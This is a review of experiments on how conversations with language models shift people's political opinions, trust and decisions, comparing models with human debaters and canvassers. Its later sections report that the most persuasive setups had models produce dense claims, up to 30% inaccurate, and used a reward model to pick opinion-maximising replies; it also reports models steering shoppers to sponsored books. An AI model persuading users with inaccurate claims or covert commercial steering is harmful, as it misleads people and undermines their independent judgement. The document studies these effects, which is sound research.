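# Persuasion by AI reasoning and trust from feeling understood: the evidence on language models

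## Terms, and how persuasion and trust are measured

Researchers who study persuasion by artificial intelligence look at how text written by language models changes what people believe and do. A language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Developers train it further to hold a conversation and follow instructions, to make assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

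People who discuss a disputed question with an AI assistant often change their opinion, and many also say that the assistant understood them. It is hard to tell whether feeling understood helps explain the change, partly because researchers use similar names for different measurements. Studies of political persuasion mostly record opinions before and after a conversation, while studies of decision-making with AI mostly record whether people take the AI's advice.

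### Belief, trust, reliance and behaviour

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as the process of altering someone's belief, position or opinion. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, drop the usual requirement of intent because a system can change its users' beliefs without its designers wanting it to. One of their cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google never meant him to believe this. This broad definition covers both offering reasons that people can inspect and manipulating them by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Experiments report a persuasion effect, which is the change in a stated belief or attitude that an argument causes, usually in points on a 0–100 scale relative to a control group. People can change their stated answer without acting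 on it.

Trust is a person's expectation that a system is able and well-intentioned, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) uses two short scales that are common in this field. The first measures emotional trust, the comfort a person feels in depending on a system, by whether people feel secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant. The second measures competent trust, and its three items cover whether the assistant gives unbiased information, is honest and has integrity. None covers how well it does the task, although competent trust is supposed to concern ability. Results for "competent trust" on this scale are therefore closer to results about perceived honesty.

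Other scales have stronger evidence behind them. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of AI, reports that scores on the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and on a three-item short form both change when researchers vary how trustworthy a system is. It also reports that short-form scores predict whether people intend to rely on the system. Neither scale measures whether the trust is deserved.

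Reliance means following a system's advice when making a decision, whether or not one reports trusting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and distinguishes overreliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice. People rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Measuring this requires a task with a known right answer. Without one, researchers can only count how many people switch to the position the system favoured.

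Trust and reliance can differ, as when a person distrusts a tool but has to use it. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems because they rated the experts higher on knowledge, but relied more on the AI systems because they found them socially easier to turn to. Such evidence can show that this difference occurs and suggest a reason for it, but not how common it is.

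Persuasion can also be measured by what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 British adults to support real petitions, and recorded both their opinion of the petition and whether they signed it with a name and email address. Effects on opinion and on signatures were almost uncorrelated (0.05) across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and weakly correlated (0.18) across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, it is not safe to infer an effect on signatures from an effect on opinions.

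Perceived understanding, also called feeling heard, is the user's sense that the model has grasped their situation, feelings or view. A typical survey item comes from *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), where Americans who had discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with a model rated their agreement with "I felt heard and understood by the AI". The rating measures the user's experience and does not show what, if anything, the model grasped. The control group had no conversation and never saw the item, so the ratings have no baseline.

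### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on changed beliefs comes from one experimental design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to use it, with 76,977 British adults. Participants first rate a political position on three 0–100 items and write a few words explaining their rating. Researchers then randomly assign each participant either to a conversation with a model instructed to argue for that position or to a control group. Afterwards, everyone rates the position again on the same scale, and the researchers compare the two groups' final ratings. In this study, the conversations could run from two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average.

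Suppose the treated group's average rises from 40 to 52, while the control group's rises from 40 to 42.

Persuasion effect = (52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 12 − 2 = 10 points

The 2-point change in the control group shows how much ratings would have moved without the argument, for instance because people think again when asked a question a second time. Random assignment justifies subtracting this change because it makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, including traits that nobody measured. Comparing only the final ratings gives the same answer here (52 − 42). Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the effect this way, and they adjust statistically for each person's first rating to make the estimate more precise.

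The measured effect of persuasion depends partly on what the control group does. In an active control, people have a conversation of similar length on an unrelated topic, so the comparison also removes any effect of simply chatting with a polite AI. The petition experiments used topics such as recycling and artificial sweeteners. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), some participants rated the claim that social media make people stupid while they discussed whether dogs are better than cats. Even with an active control, someone who has just heard ten minutes of argument for one side can guess which answer the researchers expect, and may give it for that reason.

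Moore and colleagues write the change for a single person as

(b_post − b_pre) × s

where b_pre and b_post are the ratings before and after. The sign s is 1 if the model argues for the claim and −1 if it argues against, so a positive result always means movement towards the model's side. In their design the model supports the claim when the first rating is 50 or lower and opposes it otherwise. That choice makes the control group indispensable. A person whose first rating happened to be unusually low will tend to give a higher one the next time, and without a comparison this ordinary drift would pass for persuasion.

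Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion without a control group. Their 407 participants read about a fictional city, decided whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended, and then talked with an assistant that argued against the experts' assessment. Of those who had first approved the budget, 57% switched to rejecting it. All four versions of the assistant gave counterarguments, so the study can't show how many participants would have switched without them. It offers at best a weak indication, which is that 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it despite the counterarguments.

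A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. In the invented example, it might run from 7 to 13 points. A standardised effect size is the effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings spread. A 10-point effect with a standard deviation of 25 becomes 0.4, and studies with different scales become roughly comparable. Preregistration means researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which stops them from choosing whichever comparison came out well. For example, the weak correlation between opinions and signatures came from an exploratory analysis in the first petition experiment, and Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the test for the second.

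Dropouts can bias the comparison even when participants are randomly assigned. If people who dislike the argument leave halfway, those who remain will look more persuaded than the full group was. In their study of political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues lost 1.7% to 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some sign that the losses differed between conditions. The main results held when they repeated the analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their mind.

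An average also hides differences between people. Moore and colleagues asked for a new rating after every message, which let them sort 84 people into two groups of similar size. One group's ratings barely changed, while the other's changed a lot early in the conversation and then partly reverted. With groups this different, an average effect of 10 points may match almost nobody's actual change.

### Arguments, cues, and judgements of warmth and competence

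Two older theories from social psychology supply much of the vocabulary for explaining such effects. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out one of them, the elaboration likelihood model, in 1986. They used "elaboration" to mean thinking an argument through. People who care about a question and are able to think about it take the central route, which means they weigh the arguments. If they change their minds, the change tends to last. People who lack the motive or the knowledge take the peripheral route and respond to cues, such as a speaker's title or confident tone, and the change fades sooner. The classic test of the model varies the quality of the arguments. Strong arguments should be much more persuasive than weak ones to people who weigh them, but only a little more persuasive to people who rely on cues.

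The theory is hard to apply to a chatbot because one feature of a message can work by either route. Yazan and colleagues discuss explanations framed in terms of the reader's own job. The familiar setting may act as a cue that the source is trustworthy, and it may also make the subject feel relevant enough to think about carefully. If such a message persuades, either route could explain why.

Direct tests with language models have given the theory little support so far. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message on controversial American issues with messages customised to the reader and interactive ones meant to encourage elaboration. All were about equally persuasive. The interaction may not have made people think much harder, in which case the result would not count against the theory. But it is safer to treat the two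 routes as a way to sort possible explanations than as an established account of how people respond to models.

The other theory is the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002. In this model, people judge social groups on two dimensions: warmth, roughly whether the group means well, and competence, whether it can act on its intentions. Researchers have since applied the model to machines, where these dimensions correspond closely to the two parts of trust.

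"Warmth" can mean a friendly, caring tone, which a designer can vary separately from the content of a reply, or it can mean the user's impression. Yazan and colleagues created the tone with greetings, praise and emojis, then asked participants to rate their impression on a seven-point scale. The warm versions scored 5.41 and the neutral ones 4.49, so the manipulation worked, although even the neutral versions scored above the midpoint. Tailoring the explanations to people's backgrounds also raised the neutral assistant's score, from 4.24 to 4.73. The assistant had not been told to sound friendlier, so warmth ratings evidently reflect more than tone.

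The theory also doesn't give a single prediction about friendly assistants. Yazan and colleagues cite a survey in which perceived warmth influenced trust in AI more than perceived competence did. They also cite an experiment in which cold but competent sources persuaded more than warm but incompetent ones when the audience wanted to be accurate. A friendly tone might therefore raise trust in one setting and reduce the speaker's authority in another.

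### Why mediation analysis is weak evidence of cause

Many studies are designed to show that a feature of the assistant raises trust, which in turn changes a decision or belief. Mediation analysis estimates these two links separately and multiplies them. For example, suppose a warm tone raises trust by 1 point, and each extra point of trust is associated with 4 more points of belief change. The analysis then attributes 1 × 4 = 4 points of belief change to the path through trust.

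The first number deserves more confidence than the second because random assignment determined who got the warm assistant. Participants' trust was not randomly assigned, so the second number is a correlation among people who differ in other ways too. In Yazan and colleagues' study, for instance, people who often use chatbots reported more trust. The analysis can adjust for such traits only if they were measured.

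Another problem is that participants in this experiment answered the trust questions at the end. Someone who has just rejected the experts' budget because of the assistant's arguments has a reason to describe the assistant as honest. The decision would then be producing the trust, but the mediation analysis would give much the same figure. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 2010 paper by John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha on how hard it is to establish mechanisms. In their data, higher competent trust was associated with a larger move away from the experts and higher emotional trust with a smaller one, but neither association shows what caused what. Their result on the first link, from the assistant's design to trust, is firmer. Neither the warm tone nor the tailored explanations changed trust detectably, though a sample of 407 could have missed a small effect.

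Ratings of feeling understood have the same problem, since people usually give them after the conversation has persuaded them or failed to. Asking earlier would fix the order of events but would not remove other differences between people who feel understood and people who don't. To account for those differences, researchers have to randomly assign people to treatments that make them feel more or less understood, and it is hard to do that without also changing what the assistant tells them.

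## How far conversations with a model move opinions

Conversations of six to fifteen minutes with a language model have moved people's stated political opinions by roughly 2 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. The low figures come from Americans choosing between two presidential candidates they already knew well, and the high ones from people discussing particular British policies. In the newest experiments, models were also more persuasive than every group of people researchers compared them with, including championship debaters. The lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as a person.

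### Voters in three election campaigns

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about real candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each was then randomly assigned to talk with a model that argued for one of the two. The conversations lasted three rounds of messages (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*), or about six minutes (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

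The researchers instructed the model to be positive and respectful, rely on facts and build rapport. They also gave it each participant's starting preference so that it could adapt its case. Participants knew they were talking to an AI that would try to change their minds, so the study provides little evidence about covert influence.

Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking with the pro-Harris model. Likely Harris voters moved less towards Trump after talking with the pro-Trump model, but published accounts differ on how much. Waldron (2026) reports 1.51 points in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, while Gabriela Czarnek, one of the study's authors, gives 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. People who already preferred the model's candidate became only slightly more favourable. Vargiu and Nai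 put the overall shift at 2 to 3 points.

The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland. The researchers recruited 1,530 Canadians in the week before their election and 2,118 Poles in the two weeks before theirs, and voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points in both countries. David Rand, a senior author, told Waldron that this was "a shockingly large effect to me". One likely reason for the difference is that opinions of Trump were unusually settled by 2024, so a six-minute conversation could tell American voters little that was new. A smaller experiment from the same project fits this explanation. It tested opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people have a fixed position, and the effects reached double digits. But the experiments also differed in country, candidates and timing, so the explanation is still a guess.

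Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The advertising figures come from separate experiments in those earlier campaigns, so nobody has compared the two on the same voters. The ratio also uses the American group that moved furthest, and with the overall shift of 2 to 3 points, a conversation would have two or three times the effect of an advertisement. A campaign can also show an advertisement to millions of people who never asked for it, whereas a voter has to sit down and type to a chatbot, which Rand himself calls a high bar.

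A shift of a few points in how people rate a candidate seldom changes a vote. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist who wrote a commentary on the research, told Science News that the conversations made people feel warmer about the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports Rand's estimate that about one in 25 American participants, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, changed their voting intention. These figures overstate the conversations' effect unless they already subtract the changes that a control group would show.

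The researchers also ran a version in which the model could not cite facts or data. Science in Poland reports that the effect then fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. If the Polish figure applies to the 10-point shift, about 2 points would remain. This is good evidence that factual claims, some of them wrong, accounted for much of the persuasion. But some of the drop may have come from making the model worse at conversation, because a model that has to defend a candidate's economic policy without mentioning a number or an event will give vague answers and no evidence when a voter asks for it.

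### The model against human persuaders

Comparing AI with a skilled person who has the same reader and the same amount of time is a harder test than comparing it with an advertisement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments on political attitudes, with 4,055 people and 16,088 conversations. The results favoured the AI, as did those of a fourth experiment on donations to charity.

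The experiments followed the standard design, with each persuasive conversation about one of ten British policy positions. After the first rating, an online platform randomly connected participants with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or, as the active control, GPT-4o for a chat about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Across the three experiments, the AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all prompted to persuade by providing information.

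To make the comparison fair to the humans, the researchers recruited skilled persuaders as well as ordinary people. The random laypeople were workers from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants. To find more persuasive workers, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 workers and 9,475 conversations, then invited roughly the top tenth to take part as "selected laypeople". The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

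Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 times their effectiveness relative to the AI, so a debater half as persuasive as the AI would earn £7.50. The table gives effects in points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay and preparation | Effect against control | AI's lead |
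|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12; none | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24; about 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140; issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30; about 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

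The AI's effect against control is about 13 points, the sum of the last two columns. The debaters achieved nearly two thirds of that. Selection clearly helped, since selected laypeople did about 50% better than random ones. The intervals for selected laypeople, canvassers and debaters overlap so much that the order of these three groups is uncertain.

Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the most persuasive people, because the method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, since about 20 conversations are little evidence about one person. When the researchers repeated the analysis without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates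 exceeded the AI's at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chance alone would produce about 16 if these people were all exactly as persuasive as the AI.

The AI changed opinions more than humans did on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who started out sceptical. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for someone at the 75th. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Of those who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

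In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on methods such as personal stories, appeals to values and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. However, the persuaders chose their own methods, so this comparison can't show how persuasive the same people would have been with a different method.

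Between 4% and 5% of matched participants left before giving a final rating, and in the first two experiments more left conversations with humans than conversations with the AI. The AI still moved opinions more than humans did when the researchers made worst-case assumptions about who had left.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and see its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, each marked with how far it had moved the other person's opinion, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Then they argued the same issues again.

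After eight hours of coaching, the debaters had evidently learned something about how the AI argues, since their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which is too small a change to tell from chance. They trailed the AI conversations in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 after it. (The table shows 4.6 for the debaters because it uses the AI's average over all three experiments.) The experiment had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so even a clear improvement might have come from practice. But even the top of the interval, 2.5 points, is less than half of the original gap, so this coaching was not enough to close it.

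The other change in the second experiment was to handicap the AI. In the first, the debaters had written 54 words per reply on average and taken about 95 seconds over it, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a constrained version, with a target of 51 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds. The delay was easy to impose. The length was harder, because models follow instructions about length only loosely, and the researchers had to correct each model's target from day to day:

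target for today = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 words halfway through the study. The new target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. The constrained messages averaged 55 words, close to the debaters' length, though individual messages could be longer or shorter.

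Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one. Participants were randomly assigned to one of these two versions, which supports the conclusion that letting the models write more, and faster, made them more persuasive. Conversations lasted about 6.5 turns with either version, so the number of turns can't explain the difference.

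The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't separate their effects. Length seems the more likely cause because it differed so much. The unconstrained AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation and the constrained one roughly 350, estimated by multiplying average message length by the average number of turns. The number of checkable factual claims also fell, from about 37 to about 12.

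Participants' ratings of their partner also suggest that information explains the persuasion. When the AI had to be brief, people rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale and felt they had learned about 12 points less. They also felt 6.8 points less understood, although the AI seemed 7.5 points more human. The AI without the brevity limit therefore persuaded more and left people feeling better understood, even though nobody had made it more sympathetic. But participants gave these ratings, too, after the conversation, so being persuaded may itself have raised them.

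Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of claims accounts for much of the AI's lead over humans. Across 13 combinations of persuader and experiment, the average number of claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for claims, no clear difference between AI and human persuaders remained. This evidence has the same weakness as mediation analysis, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. Persuaders who make more claims usually also write more words and cover more objections, though claims predicted persuasion better than words did when both were in the same statistical model. Even if the number of claims does matter, the data fit several explanations. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given reader, or readers might take a long list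 as a sign of a strong case, which would be persuasion by the peripheral route.

The coached debaters tied with the constrained AI despite writing less, so the tie does not show that they argue equally well. The debaters averaged 4.7 turns and about 280 words per conversation, against 6.4 turns and 350 words for the AI. The platform also slowed people down unnecessarily. It disabled copying and pasting, to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Debaters with days of research behind them therefore had to compose every message from scratch, whereas a campaign worker could paste in a prepared answer. Nobody has tested how much of the AI's lead would remain if human persuaders could do that.

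### Why an average of older studies shows no difference

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled earlier experiments in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* and reached a different result. They searched up to 22 May 2025 for studies that directly compared text from a model with text from people. Seven of 112 papers, including *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, met their conditions and supplied 12 comparisons with 17,422 participants.

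They converted each comparison to Hedges' g, a standardised effect size corrected for small samples. Here g compares the model with a human rather than a control group, and a positive value means that the model did better. The pooled g was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

A value near zero means that models and people were about equally persuasive, which could be true even if neither changed anyone's opinion. One of the pooled studies, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), found that messages from models did change attitudes on questions such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

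Still, the pooled result does differ from the results of the newer experiments. If ratings in those experiments had a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI's lead would be about 0.33 standard deviations over random laypeople and 0.18 over elite debaters, both well above the top of the pooled interval.

Length probably explains much of the difference. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, and in five of those the message was under 200 words. A model limited to 200 words cannot outdo a person by writing 1,900. The older experiments were closer in length to the constrained condition, and they produced the same result.

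The pooled studies also used weaker models, ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the early ones slightly favoured humans, and those from 2024 and 2025 brought the average up to zero. They point out that the later studies also used more conversation and tailoring, so better models may not be the reason. Two comparisons of pro-vaccination messages measured how effective readers thought the messages were, which can differ from whether anyone changed their mind.

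The 12 pooled results also varied widely. About 76% of the variation among them was beyond what sampling error would produce, so 0.02 is an average over situations in which models did better and situations in which they did worse. Hölbling and colleagues ran a regression on the type of model, the format and the subject, which appeared to explain 82% of the variation between studies. In that regression, results for single messages were 0.49 less favourable to models than results for conversations.

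That last estimate agrees with the newer experiments, but it deserves little weight because the regression estimates five differences from only 12 results. All the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 comparisons used single messages and all the Claude ones used conversations, so only the four GPT-4 comparisons can separate the effect of the format from that of the model. In those four, both conversations were about politics and both single messages were about health. The regression also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4 after adjusting for the other factors, which is hard to believe. The authors warn that it may be fitting noise.

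An earlier and much larger meta-analysis, by Huang and Wang (2023), also found AI and human communicators about equally persuasive. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, it covered 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, and AI did as well as humans on attitudes and behaviour but worse on intentions. Because the meta-analysis dates from 2023, it can include little or nothing about today's conversational models.

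The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the better guide to current models in text conversations of ten minutes or more, because they tested that situation directly and used far stronger human opponents. However, one team ran them on one platform with ten British issues, so an independent replication would be very useful. For short messages, the better estimate is still that models and people are about equally persuasive.

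### The conditions behind the numbers

All of these effects were measured in people who had agreed to take part in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, and many took part in several conversations. Participants could leave after the second turn, but those who stayed typically spent 14 minutes reading and answering political arguments, which few people do unprompted. The figures therefore estimate the effect on people who engage with the chatbot. A campaign would also need to know how many people would do so instead of closing the window.

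Participants also heard only one side. Vargiu and Nai note that real campaigns expose voters to competing messages, and that voters can avoid or ignore sources they dislike. An opposing chatbot or a sceptical friend might offset much of a 10-point shift.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says the effects measured in the election study probably understate those in ordinary life. He argues that people use AI systems continually and may trust them more when they are part of a search engine or a messaging service. That is plausible, but a study of a single conversation can't test it. Repeated exposure might add to the effect, or people might stop listening once they have heard the main arguments.

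Language models have an advantage in text because they can produce a page in a second. In speech, everyone is limited to a pace listeners can follow, so the constrained condition gives some reason to expect a smaller lead there. People may also benefit from standing and rapport in face-to-face conversation that they lack when typing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two findings that make large advantages of this sort less likely: political messages persuade only slightly more on video than in text, and adding high-quality, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. The human persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to. A friend or a family doctor starts with trust that a canvasser has to earn, and no experiment here compares an AI with someone the participant already knows.

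Nearly all of this evidence concerns candidates and public policy, where people can change their opinions without giving anything up. Shopping is one of the few other areas with comparable experiments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose an e-book that they got to keep. Of those who talked with a model instructed to promote sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles near the top.

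## Which features of an argument do the persuading

Of the features researchers have varied, the number of checkable claims in a conversation is most closely linked to how much it persuades, even though many of those claims are wrong. Larger models also persuade more, and training a model to persuade can help. Tailoring the message to the reader's age, politics or stated opinion added about half a point on a 100-point scale in the largest study. A well-known smaller study appeared to show a much bigger benefit until its authors corrected an error in September 2026.

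### Model size, training and instructions

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 19 models and 707 political positions, chosen to balance left and right. The experiments had 42,357 different participants, or 76,977 if people are counted again for each additional experiment they joined. The smallest model had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest were probably GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, but their developers don't publish the models' sizes.

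The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasion effect, with 95% intervals for three of them.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
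| Reward model added to Llama models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to give information, instead of only to persuade | 2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) | 8.3 |
| Tailoring to the participant | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) | 8.5 |

The first row comes from a line fitted through all the models:

predicted effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(k)

Here k is the computation used in initial training, relative to the leading models of May 2025. The predicted effect for a model trained with 100 times as much computation is 10.6 + 1.59 × 2, or about 13.8 points. To separate size from other differences, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models identical extra training in ordinary conversation, and found that each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points. Among commercial models, which developers train in different and undisclosed ways, size was not reliably related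 to persuasion.

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation, although they were probably the same size. This suggests that for leading models, size matters less than post-training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. But only OpenAI knows what it changed between the versions, so the comparison can't show which part of post-training made the difference.

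Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two post-training methods of their own on Llama, a family of open models from Meta. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, produced no detectable gain. The other method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will move the person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised Llama's persuasive effect by about a third on average. The largest gain from post-training was 51%, according to the paper's abstract.

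An 8-billion-parameter Llama using the reward model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. However, their reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the small Llama had help from a much larger commercial model at each turn of the conversation. A small reward model might not work as well.

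The researchers compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven alternatives, most of them taken from research on political persuasion. One alternative, which told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than the plain instruction. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the reader's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, which draws out a person's views before offering any arguments. People may use these two techniques better than models do, particularly if deep canvassing depends on a sympathetic human listener.

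### How much the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, explains many of these differences. They used GPT-4o to extract claims from 668,823 messages, and it found 466,769. Professional fact-checkers did the same for a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

Instructions that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight instructions, the uncertainty interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The pattern also held when the model changed. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instruction, where it was most persuasive, and fewer than 10 under the others. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44%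 of the differences in persuasion that the researchers' statistical models could explain.

The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so something other than the extra claims may have caused the extra persuasion. A model instructed to give evidence may also become more specific or stick more closely to the question.

The reward model offers a rough check. It added an average of 1.15 claims to the Llama conversations, which at 0.30 points per claim should have produced

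1.15 × 0.30 = 0.35 points

The actual gain was 2.32 points. If the estimate per claim applies here, about 85% of the gain came from something other than the number of claims, perhaps better-chosen claims or better wording. So, at least for this method, the number of claims matters less than the overall correlation suggests.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did. The model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

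Accuracy fell when the most persuasive models received the information instruction, which was the most persuasive one. Under that instruction, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. The March GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August version, which was less persuasive. Adding the reward model to Llama lowered its accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

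Some changes didn't involve this trade-off. Among the open models with identical extra training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning made Llama's claims about 5 percentage points more accurate and left its persuasiveness much the same. The problem seems to come from particular ways of making a model more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts may run out of well-established ones, but the experiments didn't test this explanation.

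The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training, instruction and tailoring. They used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims each, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

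### The same arguments in different forms

If people are persuaded mostly by information, presenting the same arguments in a different form should make little difference. Argyle and colleagues came close to testing this in May 2024. They had GPT-4 argue against people's existing opinions on immigration (1,862 Americans) and on controversial political topics in school classrooms (1,819). Some participants read a generic message, others read one written for someone with their background and politics, and a third group argued with the model for six turns.

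The fourth group had a motivational interview, a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

To check that the arguments stayed the same, the researchers had GPT-4o summarise the core argument of each text in one sentence. They converted the summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. The summaries from all four treatments overlapped heavily, while the full texts formed separate clusters, so the treatments differed mainly in presentation.

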